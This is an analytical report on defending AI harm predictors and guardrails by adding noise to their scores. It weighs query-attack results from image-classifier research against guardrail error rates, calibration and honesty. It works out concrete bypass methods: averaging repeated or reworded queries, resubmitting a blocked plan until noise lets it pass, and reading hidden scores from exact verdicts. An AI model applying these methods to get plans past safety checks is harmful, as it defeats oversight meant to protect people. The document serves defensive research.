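A user can cope with fresh noise by taking larger steps. A user who needs small steps, or a precise score for one plan, can instead ask the same question several times and average the answers. The true score stays the same each time, while the random amounts are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel. Security researchers call this expectation over transformation, and it is the usual test for defenses that rely on randomness.

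### How many repeats a comparison needs

The sum of $k$ independent random amounts has a variance of $k\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ to get the mean leaves noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Four answers halve the noise, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. If the user asks about plans A and B $k$ times each, the chance of putting them in the wrong order becomes

$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

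About 5 percent of a standard bell curve lies below −1.645. Setting the chance of error to 5 percent and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = 2 \times 1.645^2 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{D}\right)^2 \approx 5.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{D}\right)^2$$

With the running example's noise level of 0.5, telling apart two plans whose scores differ by 0.1 takes about 135 answers for each plan, or 270 queries in total. If the scores differ by 0.5, it takes about 6 answers per plan, and if they differ by 1, it takes 2. Halving the difference or doubling the noise quadruples the number of answers needed. Estimating a single plan's true score to within 0.1, 95% of the time, takes 96 answers.

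Averaging also works on noisy verdicts. Suppose the system shifts the guardrail's threshold by a new random amount for every query, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan with a margin of 0.5 on the safe side then passes 84 percent of the time, and a plan with a margin of 0.6 passes 88 percent. Without noise, both plans would always pass, and the user couldn't tell which was closer to the threshold. The noise makes each plan's pass rate something close to a score, and about 335 repeats per plan are enough to put the two in the right order with a 5 percent chance of error.

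### When a new question is worth more than a repeat

Asking about the same plan again uses up a query that could have gone to another plan. In the running example, a harm-seeking user might have 400 queries. Asking once about each of 400 plans and keeping the one with the highest answer gives an expected true score of about 2.65 above the average plan. Asking four times about each of 100 plans and averaging the answers halves the noise, but the expected true score is only about 2.43 above average. If the average plan has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, these scores correspond to chances of about 12.5 and 10.3 percent.

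A mixture of the two does better than either. The user can ask once about each of 300 plans, ask ten more times about each of the ten highest-scoring plans, and keep the plan with the best average. That also takes 400 queries and gives an expected score of about 2.8, or a 14 percent chance of harm. Without noise, the best of 400 plans would have an expected score of 2.97.

Repeating queries can be wasteful even in a local search with small edits. In the earlier example, where half of all edits of 0.1 helped, a user who asked once about each version needed about 356 edits, or 710 queries, to raise the score by 2. A user who asked 135 times about each version would make the right decision 95 percent of the time and need only 44 edits, but about 12,000 queries. Asking $k$ times about each version multiplies the number of queries per edit by $k$ and raises the average gain per edit by a factor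 of at most $\sqrt{k}$.

This result depends on good edits being common, and they usually become rarer as a plan improves. Suppose only one edit in ten helps. A user who asks once about each version keeps 56 percent of the good edits and 44 percent of the bad ones, and since there are nine times as many bad ones, the plan gets worse. The search makes progress only if more than 90 percent of its comparisons are right, which requires averaging more than 82 answers per version. Averaging about 170 answers per version minimizes the total number of queries, but raising the score by 2 still takes about 100,000, compared with 400 without noise. A user who abandoned unpromising edits early would need fewer. Still, averaging is worthwhile mainly when good candidates are scarce, which is also when overcoming the noise takes the most queries.

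### Unlimited repeats

Qin and colleagues extended their analysis of gradient estimation to an attacker who averages. Their Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the slope of the classifier's score $f$ never changes faster than a rate $L_1$. Let $\eta_t$ be the multiplier that turns the estimated slope into the attack's move at step $t$, and let $S_Q$ be the sum of these multipliers. With $k$ repeats, the bound is

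$$\frac{1}{S_Q}\sum_{t=0}^{Q}\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_{\mu,\nu}(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{L_0R}{S_Q}+\frac{1}{S_Q}\sum_{t=0}^{Q}\eta_t^2\,B_k$$

$$B_k = L_0^2L_1d^2\left(\frac12+\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2k}\right)+\frac{\nu^2L_0L_1^2}{\mu}\,d^{5/2}+\frac{\nu^4L_1^3(k+1)}{2\mu^2k}\,d^3$$

As in Theorem 1, the left side measures the remaining slope, and $\nu$ and $\mu$ are the sizes of the defender's noise and the attacker's step. More repeats shrink $B_k$ only partly. The fraction $2\nu^2/(\mu^2k)$ goes to zero, but the middle term doesn't depend on $k$, and the last term never falls below half its value for a single query. Qin and colleagues infer that averaging can improve an attack only to a limited extent, especially when the noise is much larger than the step.

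The leftover terms seem to come from the method of proof, though. With unlimited repeats, the attacker sees exactly $f_\nu$, which is $f$ averaged over the defender's noise. Because $f_\nu$ obeys the same limits $L_0$ and $L_1$ as $f$, the guarantee for an attack without noise applies to it. In that guarantee, the defender's noise drops out of the expression for $B_k$, leaving only the $\frac12$.

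Averaging doesn't completely remove the effect of pixel noise, because the attacker ends up attacking a slightly blurred version of the classifier. But fooling the defended classifier most of the time requires fooling roughly that blurred version anyway. A harm predictor that adds noise to its released score lacks even this protection, because the average of many answers approaches the true score.

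### Experiments with repeated queries

Qin and colleagues also tested averaging in practice, with the noise set to 0.02 and attackers sending each query once, five times or ten times. In one setting, the query budget grew with the number of repeats, from 10,000 to 100,000 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10, sending each query ten times instead of once cut the failure rate of the gradient-estimation attack NES from 48.4 to 34.2 percent, while the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 1,448 to 5,763. On ImageNet, the failure rate fell from 76.2 to 69.1 percent and the average rose from 2,532 to 7,582 queries.

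In the other setting, the attacker had 10,000 queries however often each question was repeated. These are the failure rates for some of the attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, asked once | CIFAR-10, asked ten times | ImageNet, asked once | ImageNet, asked ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
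| SignHunt | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

Averaging helped the local search Square a lot and made NES slightly worse on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues suggest that NES lost more from taking fewer steps than it gained from clearer answers. NES also needs repeats less, because each of its many probes helps cancel the noise as a repeat would, while adding information about the slope. Square decides on one change at a time, so noise in a single answer can make it keep a bad change. This explanation doesn't cover every case, since repeats made ECO worse on both collections even though it is also a search method.

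The NES figures are a poor guide to what a well-prepared attacker could do, because NES took steps of only 0.001 in these tests, a twentieth of the size of the noise. By the straight-line calculation, nearly 49 percent of its single comparisons would be wrong, and ten repeats would lower the error rate only to about 46 percent. A step of 0.01 would lower it to 39 percent without repeats. In this calculation, making the step ten times larger reduces errors as much as repeating each comparison a hundred times, as long as the slope stays roughly constant over the longer distance.

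### Noise inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues tested the same kind of attacker against noise added inside the model. They expected this noise to protect better than pixel noise for the same loss of accuracy. Noise causes mistakes on pictures whose margin is small compared with how strongly their score responds to the noise. In the deeper layers of the networks they examined, pictures whose scores responded strongly tended to have large margins, so a defender could disturb the attacker's comparisons more before ordinary users noticed many mistakes.

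For the comparison, pixel noise and internal noise were each set to a level that lowered the accuracy of VGG19 on CIFAR-10 from 96.3 to about 94.9 percent. A Square attack with 10,000 queries, one per candidate, left the classifier correct on 27.1 percent of pictures with pixel noise and 58.4 percent with internal noise, compared with 0.1 percent without a defense. When Square used the same 10,000 queries to test 1,000 candidates ten times each, the figures with noise fell to 3.2 and 23.1 percent. The NES attack again did worse with repeated queries, and the share of pictures classified correctly rose from 58.0 to 78.8 percent with pixel noise and from 77.9 to 86.0 percent with internal noise.

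Internal noise still protected better than pixel noise when the attacker averaged, but most of the protection against Square disappeared. The advantage also varied with the network. On ResNet50, the single-query Square attack left 48.8 percent of pictures correctly classified with pixel noise and 52.8 percent with internal noise, a much smaller gap.

The best number of repeats depended on the query budget, because too many repeats leave too few steps for the attack. With only 1,000 queries, VGG19 with internal noise classified 43.2 percent of pictures correctly when the SignHunt attack made each query once, 27.1 percent when it made each query five times, and 31.7 percent when it made each query ten times.

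Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, retested several random defenses with Square on CIFAR-10 and got a less clear result. They limited the averaging attack to 1,000 steps, so using ten queries per step took up to 10,000 in total. Against pixel noise of 0.02, the attack's success rate rose from 57.0 percent with one query per step to 74.2 percent with ten. But it succeeded on 79.0 percent of pictures with one query per step when it could use all 10,000 queries for new candidates. The two tests used different samples of pictures, so this difference may not mean much, but averaging gave no clear advantage over searching for longer in this experiment.

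Dashtbani and colleagues may disagree with Nguyen and colleagues because the two groups defined success differently. Nguyen and colleagues required the altered picture to fool the noisy classifier most of the time. If Dashtbani and colleagues counted a single wrong label as a success, then 10,000 single queries also gave the attack many chances to get one by luck.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested adding noise directly to the classifier's output scores, the defense most like adding noise to a harm predictor's released score. The attack's success rate rose from 56.5 percent with one answer to 69.9 percent with ten. Their own defense held up better. It multiplies all of the classifier's raw scores by one random factor, drawn anew for each query, which leaves the top label unchanged. With the widest range of factors, Square succeeded 42.5 percent of the time after ten repeats.

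This method would be hard to use on a harm predictor, where people need the predicted probability as well as the label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defense suits applications where the top label matters more than an accurate score. The narrowest range of factors they compared was 0.5 to 10, and multiplying the log-odds of a 1 percent risk by a factor in that range could produce anything from 9 percent down to about one in $10^{20}$.

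### Attackers who tune their search

In their most demanding test, Qin and colleagues gave each attack its best step size and its best number of repeats out of one, five and ten. They also tried two ways of making the classifier tolerate more noise: fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on pictures with random noise, and adversarial training, in which it learns from pictures altered to fool it. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and how often the Square attack failed.

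| Defense | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Square fails | ImageNet accuracy | Square fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2% | 74.9% | 0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training alone | 89.5% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 percentage points, and the Square attack still succeeded on more than 88 percent of pictures. The defense looks better against some other attacks, such as ECO, which failed 68.8 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so the lowest failure rate matters more than the average. The lowest on CIFAR-10 with noise alone was 5 percent, for NES, which had been weak in the earlier tests but now had its step size tuned.

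The noise did make attacks slower. On CIFAR-10, a successful Square attack took 137 queries on average without a defense and 762 with noise of 0.02. On ImageNet, the average rose only from 77 to 82. These averages exclude failed attacks, so they somewhat understate the delay.

Combining noise with fine-tuning or adversarial training gave much better protection, but neither kind of training transfers easily to a harm predictor. Fine-tuning helps because it makes the classifier less sensitive to noise in its input. If the noise is added to the released score instead, it never passes through the model, so training can't make the score easier for an honest user to read. Adversarial training would teach a harm predictor about harmful plans that it had wrongly rated as safe, which could hinder guardrail-passing search but not harm-seeking search. It also took a lot of computation for the image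 classifiers, and on ImageNet the version with noise lost nearly 17 percentage points of accuracy.

### How limited is averaging?

Qin and colleagues conclude from their theorem and experiments that averaging has only a limited effect on their defense. They emphasise that averaging takes many queries and that each further repeat helps less. The benefit does shrink, but it would also shrink for noise that averaging could remove completely. According to the $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ formula, going from one answer to five removes 55 percent of the noise, and going from five to ten removes only another 13 percent of the original amount.

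In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that random defenses don't stop determined attackers, who can average the answers or use more queries until they have a stable estimate of the slope. They propose instead altering the scores in a chosen direction, without randomness. Dashtbani and colleagues, who defend randomness, concede that enough repeated answers could cancel it, but say this would take many queries and make the attack easier to detect.

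All of these researchers are promoting their own defenses, and the two later papers share an author, so their judgments aren't independent. Still, the results with tuned attackers fit the second view better. At noise levels that lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, the best attacks succeeded on about 90 percent or more of the pictures. None of those attackers asked more than ten times, and averaging ten answers still leaves nearly a third of the noise. The case for noise alone therefore depends on attackers having few queries, and a provider would have to limit queries or detect repeated ones.

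### Fixed noise

A provider can make simple repetition useless by always giving the same answer to the same query. For example, the system could compute the random amount from the query's text and a secret key. Fixing the noise this way adds no protection against a user who asks only once about each of many different plans. In the example with 400 queries, it would rule out the two-stage search, but the user could still ask about 400 plans once each, with an expected score of 2.65.

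The provider also has to decide which queries count as the same. If every wording gets its own random amount, a user can have an AI model describe one plan in many ways and then average the scores. A good predictor gives these versions nearly the same score before noise is added, so averaging over wordings reduces the noise much as averaging over repeats does when each repeat gets fresh noise. Suppose the predictor's own scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total variance is then $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$. Rewording still works, but ordering two plans that differ by 0.1 takes about 184 wordings of each instead of 135 repeats, or about a third more.

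Averaging over wordings helps a harm-seeking user more than a guardrail-passing one. The harm-seeking user wants to know how dangerous the plan is, and averaging removes some of the predictor's own errors along with the noise. A guardrail-passing user may be looking for the one wording that the predictor gets wrong. Averaging would hide that error too, so fixed noise could be a real obstacle to this search.

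The provider might instead add the same random amount to the scores of equivalent wordings. The system would have to detect when two descriptions mean the same thing, and it would probably treat some slightly different plans as equivalent. If plans A and B share the random amount $n$, the user sees $s_A + n$ and $s_B + n$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the true scores. Subtracting one from the other gives exactly $s_A - s_B$. Each score is still misleading, but the user can tell which plan is more dangerous, and that comparison is enough to run a local search.

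A middle option is to give nearby plans noise that is similar but not identical. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the random amounts on two plans, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. For two plans that differ by 0.1, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from 44 to 33 percent, and 0.99 lowers it to 8 percent. Averaging over many wordings whose noise has correlation $\rho$ cannot bring the noise below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. The provider therefore wants a correlation near 1 between wordings of one plan and near 0 between different plans. This requires distinguishing a reworded plan from a slightly changed one, which is hard when the edits are small.

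All of this is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that the noise depends on the words of the query. The system could instead make the change depend on the true score. Two wordings with exactly the same score would then get the same answer, and two plans with different scores could still get different changes. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes a similar defense for image classifiers. It divides the scale of scores into intervals and, within each interval, returns one of two altered values. In the fixed version, the true score determines which value the user sees. In the random version, the system chooses again for every query.

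The two versions did about equally well against Fu and colleagues' attacks, none of which averaged repeated answers. After a standard Square attack with 2,500 queries, one network classified 72.3 percent of pictures correctly with the fixed version and 70.2 percent with the random one. Fu and colleagues still consider the random version easier to bypass, probably because repeating a query can reveal the true score. By their formulas, the random version's two possible answers differ by the distance from the start of the interval to the true score, so an attacker who knows the defense's settings and has seen both answers can calculate the true score exactly. Seeing both takes three queries on average if they are equally likely. The fixed version always gives the same answer, so repeating the query reveals nothing more.

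Rewording a plan can still weaken the fixed version. If the new wording moves the plan's true score slightly, the answer can switch from one value to the other, and the user may learn almost as much as from a repeat. Wider bands of scores that all lead to the same choice would make such switches rarer, but the released score would then follow a predictable path over longer stretches.

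## What the same noise costs a safety check

A malicious user isn't the only one who has to work with noisy scores. If the guardrail relies on them too, it makes a mistake whenever the noise carries an action's score across the threshold. For an action with margin $m$, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

The formula for putting two plans in the wrong order has an extra $\sqrt{2}$ because both plans' scores are noisy, whereas the guardrail compares one noisy score with a fixed threshold. At the running example's noise level of 0.5, the two error rates are:

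| Distance in log-odds | Check: wrong verdict at this margin | Search: wrong order at this difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 24% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.2% |

The check is more reliable than a user's ranking of two plans at every distance, but its mistakes are more serious. A guardrail that wrongly allows an action may let through the harm it was meant to prevent, while a user who misorders two plans wastes a few queries. At this noise level, a user who keeps the best of 100 varied plans loses only 11 percent of the gain.

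Noise therefore favors the defender only when

$$D \ll \sigma \ll m$$

Noise hinders the search without disrupting the guardrail only if the differences the search needs to detect are much smaller than the noise level and the margins of the actions the guardrail checks are much larger than it. If a user refines a plan in steps of 0.1 and honest actions have margins of 2, noise of 0.5 makes 44 percent of the user's comparisons wrong but only about one check in 32,000.

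Image classifiers can have margins that are wide compared with the noise, as they did in Byun and colleagues' tests of label-only attacks. Nobody has published the margins of a harm predictor, and there are reasons to expect them to be narrower. Suppose an honest agent proposes 10,000 actions whose true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold for blocking an action is 2 above the average. About 228 of the actions are over the threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the guardrail lets about 62 of them through and blocks about 203 actions that it should have allowed. Errors are this common because a bell curve falls steeply, so most of the actions over the threshold are only just over it.

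A safety check can tolerate more noise when actions are as easy to tell apart as reading a file and deleting a database, but harm is not always so obvious. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests guard models, which are AI models that screen requests for danger, on instructions to robots. When an instruction only implied the harm, the guards gave it a higher danger score than a control instruction between 74 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the guard. The scores for harmful and harmless instructions therefore overlapped even without added noise, and noise would increase the overlap.

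### Moving the threshold

An operator can reduce misses by lowering the threshold. Suppose the real limit is a 1 percent chance of harm, and the operator wants an action exactly at that limit to get through only 0.1 percent of the time. About 0.1 percent of a standard bell curve lies below −3.09, so the operator has to lower the threshold by $3.09\,\sigma$, or about 1.55, from log-odds of −4.6 to −6.14. The new threshold is a probability of about 0.2 percent.

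In the example with 10,000 actions, moving the threshold by that amount stops almost all of the 228 actions that are over the real limit. But it also raises the total number of blocked actions from about 370 to about 3,400, most of them blocked needlessly. If the guardrail blocks a third of an agent's actions, the agent may be too slow to use, and its operator will be tempted to raise the threshold again.

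Lowering the threshold amounts to comparing the original threshold with a cautious upper estimate of the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two tests a developer might apply to the risk an AI model adds, requiring either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. Noise widens the interval without changing the average estimate, so it makes the stricter test harder to pass. The paper also says that regulators can rule out some uses of AI because the risk estimates are too uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level. A provider that deliberately adds uncertainty would have to explain why the added uncertainty shouldn't count against it.

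How much noise increases the required safety margin depends on how accurate the predictor already is, because the predictor's own errors also require a margin. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative guardrail threshold for this reason and show how to choose one. If the Predictor's error is at most $\delta$, a score that clears a limit by $\delta$ puts the Bayesian posterior on the same side of that limit. Independent errors combine as $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the predictor's own error and $\sigma$ is that of the noise. If $\tau$ is 1, the operator already needs a safety margin of 3.09, and noise of 0.5 raises it only to 3.45. If the predictor is nearly perfect, the same noise raises the margin from almost nothing to 1.55. Noise therefore increases the margin most for accurate predictors, which are also the most useful for harm-seeking search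 and need the most protection.

Today's guards already raise more false alarms when they are set to catch more harm. The robot study set each guard's threshold using 71 harmless instructions. When the guards flagged no more than two of these, they missed 50 to 90 percent of the runs with implied harm. When the thresholds were loosened to flag seven, or 9.9 percent, the guards missed 13 to 62 percent, but they also flagged up to 13 of the 51 control instructions. The false-alarm rates on the 71 instructions are rough, since a single instruction changes them by 1.4 percentage points.

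*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* reports an experiment that shows the trade-off more clearly, because the researchers controlled the true risks. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the agent "died" and the episode ended. A guardrail removed every option whose estimated chance of causing death exceeded a threshold. One version of the guardrail averaged over all theories of how the rewards worked, and another used the most pessimistic theory that was still plausible. When the researchers counted very unlikely theories as plausible, the pessimistic guardrail rejected almost every option, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. When they counted only the leading theories, the guardrail rejected few options and the agent often died. How to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating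 it is still an open problem, according to the paper. The guardrails' scores contained no random noise, and adding it would make that problem harder.

### Submitting the same plan again

A guardrail with fresh noise in its verdict has a worse weakness than its error rate suggests. Take a harmful plan that is over the threshold by 1. The guardrail blocks it 97.7 percent of the time, which sounds fairly safe. But if a user submits it 30 times and the noise is independent each time, the chance that it gets through at least once is

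$$1-0.977^{30} \approx 50\%$$

The same chance takes four submissions with a margin of 0.5 and about 22,000 with a margin of 2. An exact guardrail would block the plan every time, so the user would have to find a different one. The noise was meant to make that search harder, but it lets the user skip it by resubmitting the same plan until it passes.

Lowering the threshold helps, but the operator now has to allow for the number of attempts when setting it. To keep the total chance of a miss at 0.1 percent over 1,000 submissions of a plan whose risk is at the 1 percent limit, the operator would have to set the threshold below 0.1 percent. If the system always adds the same noise to the same plan, resubmitting an identical plan doesn't change its score, but rewording the plan still can. The system could also store the highest risk score it has given a plan and use that score from then on, so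 that trying again could only make the verdict stricter. It would still have to recognise a reworded plan as the same one.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters switched between refusing and answering the same request. The rate averaged 7.8 percent at a temperature of 0 and 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1, where temperature is a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. At the higher setting, a single response agreed with the result of repeated sampling 90.3 percent of the time. The paper treats this randomness as a defect, and recommends low temperatures where safety is critical and a vote among several responses when the stakes are high. Adding noise to a harm predictor's verdicts would introduce the same kind of randomness on purpose. The percentages don't carry over to a harm predictor, though, because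 these models were deciding whether to answer, not estimating a probability of harm.

Repeated actions carry some danger even without noise. In the experiment with ten options, a guardrail with access to the true probabilities and a threshold of 10 percent still allowed many deaths, because small risks add up. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of causing a death, the chance of at least one death is about 93 percent. But the operator of an exact guardrail knows the largest risk that any single allowed action can carry, while a noisy guardrail will sometimes allow a much riskier action.

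### An exact check behind noisy scores

The obvious remedy is to add noise only to the scores shown to outside users. The system computes the score once, and the guardrail uses the unaltered score. The noise then causes no extra mistakes in the safety check, and resubmitting a blocked plan achieves nothing.

Some research on image classifiers studies nearly the same defense. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) analyses adding independent, bell-shaped noise with an average of zero to the classifier's output scores, as in the running example. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that output noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 blocked attacks without reducing accuracy, though an adaptive attacker with access to the model's inner workings averaged the noise away. Accuracy there means getting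 the label right. A person who asks a harm predictor for a probability needs the number itself, so noise can still harm that person even if it never changes a verdict.

In Scientist AI, even an "exact" prediction can vary between runs because the Predictor's slower mode is partly random, so a borderline action could get a different verdict on a second try. The operator could reduce this variation with a larger sample, or avoid it by always using the same sample for the same action.

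Noise does little to stop a user from searching for a plan that gets past the guardrail. Under the 2026 rule, a user sees no score for a blocked answer. If a guardrail on an agent's actions works the same way, the missing scores are what hinder this search. The user gets a noisy score only after a plan has passed, when the search has already succeeded. Noise can slow only a search among allowed plans, such as a harm-seeking user's search for plans that score closer to the threshold.

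The verdict still shows exactly which side of the threshold the score was on before noise was added. A user who knows the threshold is 1 percent and sees "allowed" next to a displayed risk of 1.5 percent can tell that the noise raised the number. The system could cap the displayed score at the threshold, but then scores near the threshold would be too low on average. A system with more possible verdicts reveals more, because each boundary between verdicts marks another point on the scale. Lu and Bengio's software-patch example has four verdicts.

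An attacker can also use exact verdicts to estimate the hidden score. The best evidence comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so many defenses hide or distort the confidence scores but leave the labels unchanged. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) calls this confidence masking and reports that it had little or no effect on attacks that used only labels. One such defense, MemGuard, stopped the attack that relied on scores but left the label-only attacks nearly unaffected. As *OSLO* (2024) explains, the strongest of these attacks measure how much an input must be changed to alter its label, since a larger change indicates that the model was more confident.

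A harm predictor's verdicts could leak its scores in the same way, because a plan far over the threshold needs more changes before it passes. Suppose a user could add up to 31 precautions to a plan, one after another, each lowering the score by exactly 0.1. Five exact verdicts, each halving the remaining possibilities, would show how many precautions the plan needs, and so give its score to within 0.1. Averaging noisy scores to a similar precision takes about 96 answers. This example overstates how quickly verdicts would reveal a score, since real precautions don't have equal, known effects. Label-only membership attacks also typically need many queries, and they struggle to identify many training records without false alarms. Still, if the verdicts are exact, adding more noise to the scores eventually stops helping, because the user can ignore the scores and use the verdicts instead.

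Noise in the threshold would make this measurement less precise but let harmful plans through on repeated attempts. As a compromise, the system could lower the threshold by a random amount each time and never raise it above the real limit. Repeated attempts would then never get a plan over the limit approved. However, honest users would see more false alarms, and a patient user could still learn something from how often a plan passes.

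### Honest users who search

Even with an exact check, noise does little harm to honest users only if they ask single questions with clear answers. Qin and colleagues want noise that barely changes the classifier's ordinary predictions but disturbs the attacker's estimates as much as possible. They add it to every query because a defender can hardly tell normal queries from malicious ones. This works for pictures because someone who wants to know what a photograph shows doesn't need to submit many slightly different versions of it, but people who use a harm predictor to plan something do need to compare versions.

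A planning agent might write ten plans and choose the one with the lowest displayed risk. In the running example, where the average risk is 1 percent, the chosen plan typically shows a risk of 0.18 percent, but its true risk is about 0.25 percent. The agent still picks a fairly safe plan, but it reports too low a risk because part of the low score is luck. An exact internal check of the chosen plan would correct the reported risk if the system passed on the result.

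If the guardrail itself is noisy, an agent that revises its plan after every refusal can accidentally do what an attacker would do on purpose. If its small revisions leave the plan over the threshold by 1, it will get a false approval after about 44 attempts on average. Limiting the number of revisions would help, but it would also stop some agents that were making their plans safer.

Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI for researchers, among others, and researchers often need to detect small differences more than attackers do. The noise will make a toxicologist comparing two storage methods, with risks of 1 and 1.1 percent, rank them in the wrong order 44 percent of the time, the same error rate a poisoner would face. The toxicologist may be worse off overall, because a poisoner can switch to a completely different plan with a much higher score, while the toxicologist has to find out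 which of these two methods is safer.

Safety testers, like attackers, search for harmful plans that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. If they test a noisy version, they may find fewer of these plans and conclude that the predictor is more accurate than it is. Repeating each question also requires more queries. *The Instability of Safety*, for example, recommends at least three responses per prompt when testing refusals. Bengio and colleagues suggest red-teaming (searching for failures as an attacker would) as a way to refute the claim that training rarely produces dangerous Predictors. Noise would weaken that test too, so testers need exact answers. Giving exact answers to testers but not to the public requires deciding whom to trust, and noise alone can't do that.

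### What noise does to calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Among 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 1 percent, about 10 should lead to harm. Calibration matters because a guardrail's threshold is meant to limit the actual risk of harm. If actions with a score of 1 percent cause harm 3 percent of the time, a 1 percent limit allows actions that are three times as risky as intended.

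Adding noise to a calibrated predictor makes its extreme scores too extreme, because very low and very high displayed scores are partly due to chance. If the average action has a risk of 1 percent and the true scores are spread as in the running example, actions with a displayed risk of 0.1 percent will cause harm about 0.18 percent of the time, and those with a displayed risk of 10 percent about 7 percent of the time. The error at the low end is more dangerous, because people are likely to go ahead with actions that appear low-risk.

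Noise that averages zero in log-odds doesn't average zero in probability. A true risk of 1 percent will be displayed as about 1.13 percent on average, because an upward step in log-odds adds more to a small probability than an equal downward step removes. Someone who adds up the displayed risks of many actions will therefore overestimate the total. The operator could subtract a small correction, but then the log-odds would be too low on average.

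An operator can repair calibration without removing the noise. With a noise level of 0.5, the true score is on average 80 percent as far from the population's average as the noisy score is, so the system can pull every noisy score toward that average before releasing it, with a small correction for the remaining spread. The released score is then the best estimate for somebody who knows only the noisy score. This adjustment doesn't hinder an attacker, because it keeps the scores in the same order. It works only for the population that the operator had in mind. A batch of plans from a malicious user will have a different average and spread, so their corrected scores will be wrong.

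Existing guard models have calibration problems even before anyone adds noise. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers nine such models on 12 benchmarks. They tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was significantly worse under jailbreak attacks, which use specially written prompts to get around a model's safety rules. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, helped. (This temperature is different from the setting that makes output random.) For a harm predictor, plain temperature scaling would correct poorly for added noise, because it pulls scores toward 50 percent instead of toward the average risk. For example, dividing log-odds of −4.6 by 1.25 would turn a risk of 1 percent into about 2.5 percent. Because the guard models' calibration worsened under attack, a harm predictor's scores may also be least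 trustworthy on the questions that malicious users ask.

### Noise and the promise of honesty

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper defines an honest Predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, which means that its answers depend on its data and starting assumptions and never on the effects those answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, but releasing a number other than its estimate to frustrate a poisoner seems to be the kind of strategy this definition rules out.

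However, the definition applies to the Predictor, and the noise would come from the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues write $Q$ for the trained Predictor and $\widetilde{Q}$ for the released answers, and they note that the two may differ. The guardrail already withholds answers because of their consequences, and they say that this doesn't compromise the Predictor, since the guardrail is a separate and explicit safety rule. Noise in the scaffold would likewise leave $Q$ honest, as long as nobody trained $Q$ on the noisy answers. But unlike a user who gets "no prediction", a user who gets 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent has no way to notice that the answer was altered.

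Bengio and colleagues also require that explicit, audited criteria govern every choice the scaffold makes. Noise can meet this requirement if the operator publishes the noise level and the reason for it, generates each random amount from a secret key, and lets auditors recompute it later. These records matter because noise can hide deliberate changes to the scores. An operator who secretly lowered every score by 0.1 could blame chance for any single answer. An auditor without the key would need about 200 answers with known true scores to have a good chance of noticing the bias, but one with the key and the original scores could find it at once.

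The hardest requirement to satisfy concerns the effects of the answer itself. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when a warning about an accident makes people more careful. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a released value $q$ to satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \operatorname{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

The $\operatorname{do}$ means that the system actually releases $q$ rather than just considering it. The Predictor's estimate must still be $q$ once the Predictor accounts for people seeing $q$. If no value satisfies this exactly, the scaffold may choose one that comes close.

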